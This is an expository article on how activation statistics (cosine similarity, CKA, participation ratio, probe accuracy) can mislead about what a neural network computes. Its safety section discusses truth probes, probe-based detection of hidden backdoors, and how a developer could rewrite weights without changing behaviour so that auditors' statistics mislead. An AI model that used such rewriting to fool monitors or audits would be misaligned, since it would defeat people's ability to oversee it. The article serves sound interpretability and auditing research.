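# When summary statistics of a neural network's activations mislead about what it computes

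## Four statistics and the claims drawn from them

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activation. In a large language model, this vector has several thousand entries for every token (a word or a piece of one), and nobody can interpret it just by reading it. Researchers therefore usually condense activations into a single number: how closely two vectors align, how alike two layers are, how many dimensions the activations spread over, or how accurately a simple model can predict some property from them. These numbers describe the activations, but people mostly use them to draw conclusions about what the network uses and how it will behave. Those conclusions can be wrong even when the numbers describe the activations accurately.

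*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a clear example. Emneby and colleagues studied a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that other researchers had trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and these probabilities make up the belief state. Using ordinary least squares, they fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the belief state, which it recovered almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009. They then shifted the activations so that the map's output changed from one belief state to another, and compared the network's predictions with those implied by the new belief state, but the network's predictions had barely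 changed.

The researchers fitted a second map with a penalty on large weights. It recovered the belief state about forty times less accurately than the first, but shifts along its directions moved the predictions nearly as they should, with an error of 0.002 after the shift, compared with 0.21 for the first map. The researchers had chosen the size of the penalty by how well the shifts worked, which gave the second map some advantage. Still, anyone choosing between the maps by accuracy alone would have picked the first, whose directions were much worse for shifting the predictions.

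### Activations, the residual stream and directions

In a transformer every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

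$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. The stream at any layer thus equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything that earlier components have written. Whatever one layer writes stays there until something cancels it, whether or not any later layer reads it.

A neuron, which is a single entry of an activation vector, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for properties along directions, which are unit vectors $v$ in activation space. The value of an activation $h$ along $v$ is $v^\top h$. A direction might represent truth, or the model's tendency to refuse a request. The same property may have other directions too, and Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls refusal may be only part of how a model represents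 refusal.

### The four statistics

Cosine similarity compares two vectors by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, so even a cosine as high as 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the squared length in other directions.

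Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations, for example from two layers or two networks, on the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this purpose. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

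where the subscript $F$ means that the matrix counts as one long vector when taking inner products and lengths. The left-hand form is the easier one to understand. Neuron 12 in one network has no counterpart in another, so comparing columns directly would be pointless. CKA instead starts from the Gram matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, the tables of inner products between the activations of every pair of inputs, and takes the cosine similarity of the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when the pairs of inputs that have large inner products in one set also have them in the other.

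The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions a set of activations spreads over. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, that is, the variances along its principal directions, then

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is exactly $D$ when $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that it is more appealing than the matrix rank because a tiny extra eigenvalue hardly changes it but raises the rank by one. For the same reason, large variances dominate the ratio. If one direction has variance 100 and ten have variance 1, the ratio is $110^2/10{,}010$, or about 1.2, although the activations vary along eleven directions.

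A probe is a small model that predicts a property $y$ from an activation. The linear version computes

$$\hat y = g(Wh+b),$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the raw output into a prediction such as a class label. Probe accuracy is the share of examples, preferably ones that the probe did not train on, for which $\hat y = y$. For a continuous property such as the belief state, researchers report the prediction error instead.

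### Five claims of increasing strength

Researchers use these statistics to support a range of claims, some much stronger than others. Refusal is a convenient example.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Activations for refused and answered prompts lie far apart | A statistic of the activations |
| Decodability | A probe can predict from this layer whether the model will refuse | Probe accuracy on new examples |
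| Causal use | Changing what this layer represents about refusal changes whether the model refuses | An intervention |
| Mechanism | These components detect a harmful request, and those turn the result into a refusal | An account of the computation, with each step tested |
| Prediction | The model will refuse harmful requests of a kind that nobody has tried | Tests on such requests, or good reason to think that the mechanism operates there too |

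Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyze the same example using a coarser scale, Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Pearl separates association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this one case, would changing A have changed B?), and evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Shape and decodability are both on the association rung. A probe that predicts refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer but, on their account, not the claim that the layer computes refusal, which papers often make from this evidence.

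### Interventions

To test causal use, a researcher has to change an activation during a run and see how the output responds.

Ablation removes a direction or a whole component from a network's computation. Ablating a unit direction $v$ changes the activation $h$ to $h-(v^\top h)\,v$, whose projection onto $v$ is zero. To ablate a whole component, a researcher replaces its output with zero, its average, noise, or its value on some other input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for missing parts, prefers the last of these because the network actually produces such values.

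Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), researchers can test whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour by copying it from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, and whether it is necessary by copying the other way. A patch can also change an activation along only one direction. In the language model Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues took the activation for a person born in the 1920s, replaced its value along a direction $v$ with the value for a person born in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the 1980s. When $v$ was the direction of their least-squares probe for birth year, the error was the same as with no intervention.

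Steering means adding a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $h$, giving $h+\alpha v$, and checking whether behaviour changes correspondingly. In the belief-state experiment, the researchers added the smallest vector that would change the probe's reading by the intended amount. The reading therefore changed exactly as planned, but the output did not change.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction from the outcomes of interventions. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) rotate the activation into new coordinates, replace some of those coordinates with their values from another run, and rotate back. They adjust the rotation by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the output matches what a hypothesis about the network predicts.

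All four have pitfalls of their own, such as pushing a network into states that it never otherwise reaches.

### Why evidence for one claim does not carry to the next

The participation ratio and CKA don't use labels, so they don't measure whether a property can be decoded from the activations. In the example with eleven directions, a property could lie entirely along one of the ten low-variance directions. A linear probe could then decode it without error, even though the activations look nearly one-dimensional.

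The four statistics can't show whether a network uses a property that can be decoded from its activations. Suppose we choose a direction $v$ at some layer and alter the later layers so that they ignore whatever lies along $v$. The activations at the chosen layer and all four statistics stay the same, but whether the network uses the property may have changed. No refinement of the statistics can fix this, because their formulas don't include the later layers. The problem can also arise without deliberate changes to a network. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, linear probes could decode a puzzle's constraints from a reasoning network, but ablating their directions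 on Sudoku and maze tasks had about as little effect as ablating random ones.

A successful intervention does not establish how a network computes its answer. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a part of the activation that behaved, in every test they ran, like a variable recording whether the first word entails the second. But that part split into two pieces, one for the identity of each word, so the network was storing both words there and had not yet worked out the relation between them. The intervention results alone could have been taken to show that the network computes lexical entailment at that site. In a different network, trained to judge whether two pairs both contain equal objects or both contain unequal objects, the same method found representations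 of equality that did not split in this way. Interventions on the whole variable had succeeded perfectly in both networks.

Mechanisms have limits as a basis for prediction, since they are usually incomplete and always come from a particular set of inputs. A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers credit with a behaviour. Barez and colleagues say a typical circuit explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. The rest may matter most on unusual inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit was brittle when the inputs changed.

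A high similarity score between two networks' activations does not guarantee that the networks behave alike, though people are tempted to infer this directly from the score. The measure may miss the difference that matters. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) observe in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two networks behave differently, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. The converse does not hold, since two networks that behave alike may have quite different activations.

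### What is at stake for safety

Activation statistics seem to offer developers and auditors a way to learn things about a model that its answers alone may not reveal. A probe for truthfulness may lead them to conclude that a model is honest. If a probe can no longer find some dangerous knowledge after training meant to remove it, the model appears to have forgotten it. A high CKA score between a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) suggests that little has changed. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting under fine-tuning, includes CKA among its measures. The last two inferences are doubtful. Barez and colleagues consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low probe accuracy that a property is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it. CKA, as just noted, does not settle whether two models behave alike.

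The most direct test concerns honesty. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing truth probe to the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to give false answers about factual statements. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the latents by alignment with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-16 lists had two latents in common. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both criteria (drawn from longer lists) flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%.

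So alignment with the probe was a poor guide to what drove the answers, but not a worthless one. 6% is well above 1%, and when the researchers repeated the experiment over five resamples, the averages were closer together, at 10.5% for the shared latents and 5.9% for the probe's own. Across 800 statements, ablating the shared latents turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" only 4 times. The model had become more inclined to answer "False", not more truthful, but someone who checked only whether its behaviour changed could easily have reported this as control over honesty.

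Some safety uses don't need causal evidence. A monitor that raises an alarm when a model is about to misbehave can rely on a direction the model doesn't use, as long as the direction correlates with misbehaviour on the inputs being monitored. Barez and colleagues describe a successful example, in which simple linear probes detected a hidden backdoor in a language model although the probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Removing a capability by deleting a direction does need causal evidence, because deleting a direction the model doesn't use won't remove the capability.

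### When a statistic has misled

A statistic has misled someone if they drew a specific conclusion from it and an intervention, a worked-out mechanism or the network's behaviour contradicts that conclusion. A noisy estimate is not misleading by itself, and neither is a correct statistic from which nobody drew an unsupported conclusion. The contradicting evidence must also address the same claim, so a failed steering experiment does not refute a claim that information can be decoded from the activations.

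The belief-state experiment shows why the conclusion needs to be stated precisely. The belief state was linearly decodable from the activations, but the network did not make its predictions by reading the directions the probe found, although the probe's near-perfect accuracy had made that seem likely. It would also have been wrong to conclude that the network does not use the belief state, because Emneby and colleagues found other directions in the same activations, both with the penalised fit and with DAS, along which changing the belief did change the predictions.

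## Which invariances a claim needs

Different weights can always produce the same outputs as a network's own weights. Anyone with access to the weights can apply a function-preserving reparameterization, which changes the weights and activations but leaves every output the same. Reviewers can use this as an easy first check. A statistic offered as a fact about what a network computes should keep its value under reparameterization, because the network still computes the same thing. Karasan (2026) states this as a formal criterion in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* and also uses reparameterization as an experiment. The inputs and outputs stay fixed, so any change in the statistic must come from the choice of coordinates.

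Claims about one particular set of weights don't need these invariances. For example, a monitor that reads a direction in a deployed model only has to work on that model's weights. Invariance alone also doesn't make a statistic useful, since a constant is invariant to everything.

### Rewriting a network without changing its outputs

The simplest rewriting reorders hidden units. An MLP computes $W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\phi$ acts on each hidden unit separately. For any permutation matrix $P$, replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$ changes the order of the units but not the output.

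In many networks $\phi$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any $\alpha>0$, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. This multiplies its activation by $\alpha$ without changing its contribution to the output, and we can choose a different $\alpha$ for each unit. We can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a new unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, without changing the output.

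The residual stream can be rotated without changing what the network computes. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) and replace the stream $h$ with $Rh$ at every layer. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers, describes how to change the weights to match. A matrix $W$ that reads from the stream becomes $WR^\top$, and one that writes to it becomes $RW$. A reading matrix then computes $WR^\top Rh = Wh$, so the attention modules and MLPs receive their old inputs and write rotated versions of their old outputs.

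Normalization complicates this. Before a module reads the stream, models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 apply RMSNorm, which divides $h$ by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Rotation preserves the root mean square but interferes with the gains, which act on individual coordinates. If we first fold the gains into the next weight matrix, any rotation works. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so a rotation must preserve that mean. Karasan writes this condition as $R\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring linear layers, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

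If the gains stay in place, far fewer changes of coordinates preserve the model's outputs. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that RMSNorm then allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs (provided the coordinates can be distinguished by their gains), and that LayerNorm allows only reordering and one sign flip of the whole stream. Allowed changes moved the output scores of seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. LayerNorm does not allow signs to be flipped independently, and doing so in GPT-2 moved the output scores by 105.8.

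When one linear map directly follows another, we can apply any invertible linear transformation to the activations between them without changing the output, as long as the second map compensates. For example, an attention head computes value vectors with one matrix and turns them into its output with another. Theus and colleagues note that only the product of the two matrices matters, so we can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between them.

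### How the four statistics respond

The table shows which of these changes alter each statistic. For cosine similarity, both vectors are activations of the same network and change together. For CKA, only one of the two networks changes. The probe is linear, with no penalty on its weights and more training examples than dimensions, and is retrained after the change. The CKA entries for rotation, uniform scaling and general linear maps match those Kornblith and colleagues list, and the rest follow from the formulas.

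| Change to the activations | Where outputs can stay the same | Cosine similarity | Linear CKA | Participation ratio | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Any hidden layer | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotation | Residual stream | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Uniform scaling | ReLU layers; residual stream with RMSNorm | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Per-coordinate scaling | ReLU layers, with positive factors | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
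| General invertible linear map | Between two linear maps | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Duplication of some units | Any hidden layer | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |

So the same statistic can be sound at one site and unsound at another. Cosine similarity, CKA and the participation ratio don't change when the residual stream is rotated, but all three can change when the units inside a ReLU layer are rescaled. Per-coordinate scaling also makes cosines between learned vectors arbitrary in some matrix factorization models. A statistic built from rotation-invariant quantities can still change under rotation. Karasan tested a method that counts components by comparing the eigenvalues with those of shuffled data, and the count changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases although the eigenvalues had not.

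Cosines between vectors from different networks are even less reliable, because merely reordering one network's coordinates changes them. The same problem affects anything people copy from one network to another coordinate by coordinate. Sweeney took a small trained update that gave Qwen2.5-1.5B an accuracy of 0.945 at classifying sentiment, and moved it to a rewritten copy of the model. After Sweeney reordered the update's coordinates and flipped their signs to match the copy, accuracy was 0.944. With the right order but the wrong signs, it was 0.523, no better than without the update.

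Probe accuracy is the most invariant of the four statistics, but it can still change when the network's function does not. Retraining the probe can undo any invertible linear map, because if the activations $h$ become $Ah$, the probe's weights $W$ can become $WA^{-1}$. This invariance can fail if the probe is frozen, or if its weights are penalized, since some directions then take larger weights to read than others. A more serious problem is that probe accuracy is not invariant to *adding* units. If a network gains a hidden unit with outgoing weights of zero, a probe on that layer can decode whatever the unit computes, even though the network behaves as before.

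### The cost of too much invariance

It would be natural to conclude that more invariance is always better, and to look for a similarity measure that ignores every change in the table. Kornblith and colleagues show why this goes wrong. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two networks for $n$ inputs, each network has $p\ge n$ units, and both matrices have rank $n$. Then some invertible $A$ satisfies $Y=XA$. (Add rows to $X$ and $Y$ until both are square and invertible, giving $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and take $A=\tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y$.) A measure $s$ that ignores invertible linear maps must then give

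$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

for any third set of activations $Z$. It assigns the same score to every network, trained or not. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, such a measure contains no information at all. The same algebra lets an unpenalised linear probe fit any labels perfectly when it has at least as many dimensions as training examples, so its training accuracy is equally empty.

A measure that ignores both rotations and per-coordinate rescaling ignores all invertible linear maps, because every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of the coordinates, followed by another rotation. A single measure that suits both the residual stream, where the choice of rotation is arbitrary, and ReLU layers, where the scale of each coordinate is arbitrary, therefore needs more inputs than dimensions.

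Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of activations along a direction carries information worth keeping. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components. A measure that discards scale gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their largest components or only in their smallest. They therefore chose CKA, which ignores rotation and uniform scaling but no more general transformation. CKA is a reasonable choice for testing whether two training runs arrived at similar activations, but a risky one for testing whether two networks compute the same function.

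### Two identical functions with a CKA of 0.02

Duplicating units is enough to show the risk. Take four inputs and two features, with values $a=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $b=(1,-1,1,-1)$. Both features have mean zero, they are orthogonal, and they have the same length. Network A has $M$ units that compute $a$ and one that computes $b$. Network B has one unit that computes $a$ and $M$ that compute $b$. Both output $a+b$: each gives a weight of $1/M$ to every copy of its duplicated feature and a weight of 1 to the other. Their Gram matrices are

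$$K_A = M\,aa^\top + bb^\top,\qquad K_B = aa^\top + M\,bb^\top.$$

Because $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal, the cross terms vanish. Up to a common factor, the inner product of the two matrices is $M+M$ and each has length $\sqrt{M^2+1}$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

This is 1 when $M=1$, 0.6 when $M=3$, 0.20 when $M=10$ and 0.02 when $M=100$. The two networks give the same output on every input at each of these values of $M$.

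Other statistics mislead here too. At $M=10$ the participation ratio of both networks is $11^2/101$, or about 1.2, although the output depends equally on two features. The cosine similarity between the activations for inputs 1 and 2 is 0.82 in Network A and −0.82 in Network B. A linear probe decodes both features perfectly from either network. Scaling up a single ReLU unit by $\sqrt{10}$ has the same effect as making ten copies of it, because it adds as much to the Gram matrix.

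Conversely, CKA can be high when two networks compute different functions. If two networks have the same hidden layer, but one readout computes $a+b$ and the other computes $a-b$, CKA between the hidden layers is exactly 1 even though the functions disagree on all four inputs.

### How far function and geometry can separate

These examples are special cases of a more general result. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the complete set of optimal weights for a network with two linear layers, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. For any invertible $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ doesn't change the output, but the inner product between the hidden activations for inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ becomes $x_i^\top W_1^\top Q^\top Q\,W_1x_j$. With enough hidden units, these inner products can be chosen almost freely. In one demonstration, the hidden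 activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solves its task perfectly. The researchers conclude that function and representation are dissociable, meaning that networks with the same function can have different geometry and networks with different functions can have the same geometry.

The standard ways of comparing networks can give different results for equivalent solutions. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among equivalent solutions, and a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working. When they used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's, the fit depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function.

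Solutions whose weights have the smallest possible total squared length do have a fixed geometry. For these, $W_1=R\sqrt S\,V^\top$ and $W_2=U\sqrt S\,R^\top$, where $USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the best linear map for the task and $R$ is any matrix of the right size with orthonormal columns. The inner products are then $x_i^\top VSV^\top x_j$, which depend only on the data because $R$ cancels.

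Braun and colleagues then found that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards a fixed geometry. Good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not, because both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. With noisy weights, the expected loss rises with $\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$, where $X$ here holds one input per column, because large activations amplify errors in the readout and large readout weights amplify errors in the activations. The solutions that minimise this sum also have a unique Gram matrix, but it generally differs from that of the minimum-weight solutions. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore score below 1 even when the task determines the geometry of each.

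For nonlinear networks, they had demonstrations but no complete theory. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Every predicted label on the training set stayed the same, though the exact scores may have changed. Other changes to the network that preserved its outputs exactly could also make the Gram matrix stop reflecting the digit classes.

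Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, supplied much of the missing theory for networks with one hidden layer. They show that a broad family of function-preserving rewritings affects the hidden activations in only three ways: adding features, duplicating them and scaling them. The uncentred Gram matrix is a sum with one term for each unit, so it splits into two parts,

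$$K=\underbrace{\sum_{\ell}\gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^\top}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \gamma'_k\, u_ku_k^\top}_{\text{auxiliary}},$$

where the $f_\ell$ are the values, over all inputs, of features that the function depends on, and the $u_k$ are those of features whose effects on the output cancel or vanish. With ReLU units, all the weights $\gamma_\ell$ and $\gamma'_k$ can take any positive values without the output changing. Nothing prevents the auxiliary part from swamping the essential part.

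Theiss and colleagues measure similarity by correlating the entries above the diagonal of two Gram matrices, a method from neuroscience closely related to CKA. Networks that compute the same function can have different scores against a fixed reference, and the range of possible scores grows with network width until it reaches limits that do not depend on the function. If the inputs are affinely independent, as they typically are when there are no more of them than input dimensions, those limits are 1 and −1 for every reference. For 100 such inputs, 4,949 extra hidden units are always enough to reach them.

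Their illustration uses XOR, the task of detecting whether two inputs of ±1 differ. They trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units from random starting weights. Of these, 296 converged, reaching six types of solution that fall into two families. Up to scaling, a typical member of one family computes $(|x_2-x_1|-1)/\sqrt2$, and a typical member of the other $(1-|x_1+x_2|)/\sqrt2$. These functions agree on the four training inputs but disagree elsewhere, for instance at $(0,0)$. The Gram matrices of the two families are almost uncorrelated, which is reasonable because the functions differ. But by adding units, the researchers also produced networks that compute exactly the same function and have almost uncorrelated Gram matrices, as well as networks that compute different functions and have highly correlated Gram matrices.

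Minimising the squared length of the weights also largely removes this freedom. For a ReLU unit, the length $w$ of the incoming weights (counting the bias) and the length $r$ of the outgoing weights affect the output only through their product $c=wr$. For a fixed product, $w^2+r^2$ is smallest when $w=r=\sqrt c$, where it equals $2c$. The unit then enters the Gram matrix with weight $w^2=c$. If several copies share a total contribution $\beta$, their weights in the Gram matrix add up to $\beta$ however they split it. Auxiliary features disappear because they add to the squared length without affecting the output. In the duplication example, ReLU networks with minimum-norm weights would have identical Gram matrices and a CKA of 1 for every $M$.

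The result also requires that the function determine how much a ReLU unit and its mirror image, which has the opposite incoming weights, each contribute, because the two have the same nonlinear part and differ only in a linear term. Theiss and colleagues prove that the function does determine this when the features satisfy a linear independence condition and the network has enough units to realise the split. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions, and for each of them the minimum-norm geometry is the same at every width.

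### Nearly equal outputs

The final layer is a partial exception because the outputs constrain its activations much more tightly. A language model typically assigns the next token $y$ a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is a vector for the token. If two models of the same width give exactly the same probabilities, and their token vectors span all dimensions, then their final activations satisfy $f(x)=Af'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$.

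Two real models never have exactly the same output distribution, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal distributions don't guarantee similar activations. They built pairs of models in which each label has its own cluster of activations, but the clusters are in a different order in each model. The order affects only which wrong labels come second or third. As they lengthened the vectors $g(y)$ from 3 to 18, both models became more confident, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the activations, which is 1 if one set is an invertible linear map of the other, never rose above 0.001.

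They also found reordered clusters in ordinary image classifiers. With two-dimensional final activations, one network placed trucks between cars and ships, and a retrained copy placed them between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the construction because the networks' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

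A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that if two models' logits (the scores before conversion to probabilities) are close enough, their final activations must be close to linearly related. A change in the logit of a label with a tiny probability barely affects KL divergence but counts fully towards a distance between logits. This difference matters in distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually by minimising KL divergence. On an image dataset with labelled attributes, students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions yet lose attributes that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the logits kept those attributes much better.

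### Do trained networks come near these constructions?

There are reasons to expect ordinary training to avoid the worst cases. When Braun and colleagues trained their digit classifier from small initial weights, its activations reflected the digit classes. They cite work suggesting that gradient descent implicitly favours solutions with small norms, though their own theory covers only which solutions exist, not which ones training finds. Theus and colleagues offer indirect evidence from much larger networks. After aligning independently trained GPT-2 models by permutations, rotations and similar rewritings, they could move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other with little or no rise in loss, as one would expect if the models differed largely by such rewritings. Width may also help, since Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar final activations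 in small synthetic tasks. This is compatible with the result that width enlarges the range of possible geometries, because training might use little of that range.

One argument for convergence is contravariance, the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions and so force networks to resemble one another. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formalizes this idea as theorems. Suppose that the activations of two networks are linearly related at two adjacent layers, and that the task forces the first of these layers to use at least $m$ of its $d$ units. Then at least a fraction $m/d$ of that layer's units have individual counterparts in the other network. If the networks are also minimal, meaning that no layer contains redundant units, then networks that agree at the final layer almost always agree at the earlier layers too. In transformers, the matching units are inside the MLPs,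 while the residual stream aligns only up to a linear map.

The dispute is over minimality. Theiss and colleagues object that networks usually grow with the difficulty of their tasks, so the set of solutions need not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi reply that having more weights than necessary doesn't mean that most units are idle, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. That is a fair point about idle units, but the duplication example still holds, because two networks can use all the same features and differ only in how many units, or how much scale, they devote to each. Yamins and Nayebi accept this. Their theorems match features without counting copies, and they list raw CKA among the measures that unequal duplication and scaling can distort. They also prove that a linear CKA close to 1 implies that one set of activations is nearly a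 rotated and rescaled version of the other. A low score, however, may reflect only differences in how the networks duplicate and scale the same features.

Yamins and Nayebi say that measuring how much trained networks differ in this respect would take pruning, ablation or retraining at restricted widths. A reviewer can test a conclusion about a particular model much sooner by rescaling or duplicating some of its units and recomputing the statistic. If modest changes reverse the conclusion, it depends on training having picked a favourable set of weights, and whoever draws it needs evidence that this happened. An auditor has less reason to assume so when the weights come from a developer with a stake in the result, because the developer could have rewritten them after training without changing the model's behaviour.

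## Comparing activations and directions by cosine similarity

Cosine similarity can mislead in the residual stream, even though rotating the stream leaves it unchanged. Adding the same vector to every activation changes it, as does stretching individual coordinates, and trained networks often have large offsets and a few very large coordinates.

Researchers compare the activations for two inputs to see whether a network treats the inputs alike. They also compare two directions, such as steering vectors for anger and surprise, to see whether both represent the same thing. Cosine similarity between activations misleads mostly because of offsets and scales. It is harder to know what similarity to expect between directions.

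### Shared offsets

Take two inputs that have nothing in common. Their activations $x$ and $y$ have 1,000 coordinates, which vary independently with variance 1. Every coordinate has mean zero except one, whose mean is 100. Then

$$x^\top y\approx 100^2=10{,}000,\qquad \|x\|^2\approx\|y\|^2\approx 100^2+1{,}000=11{,}000,$$

so the cosine is about 0.91. For any offset $\mu$, with $d$ coordinates of variance $\sigma^2$, it is about $\|\mu\|^2/(\|\mu\|^2+d\sigma^2)$. After subtracting the mean it is about 0, give or take 0.03.

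The offset also narrows the range of cosine similarities. If the cosine after subtracting the mean is $\rho$, the raw cosine is about $0.91+0.09\rho$. Two activations that point in opposite directions after subtracting the mean still have a raw cosine of about 0.82, which most readers would take for strong similarity even though it is the lowest possible value.

Offsets of this size occur in practice. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) compared speech recordings using emotion2vec, a network that classifies emotion in speech. Two unrelated recordings had a raw cosine of 0.713, so Kuli subtracted the mean before comparing recordings.

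An offset may have no bearing on what the network computes. If the next layer computes $Wh+b$, we can replace $h$ with $h+c$ and $b$ with $b-Wc$, and the output stays the same. This is another function-preserving reparameterization. CKA and the participation ratio ignore it because they subtract the mean first, but the raw cosine does not. (In a residual stream with RMSNorm the offset does affect the computation, because it changes the length that the normalization divides by. It inflates the cosine all the same.)

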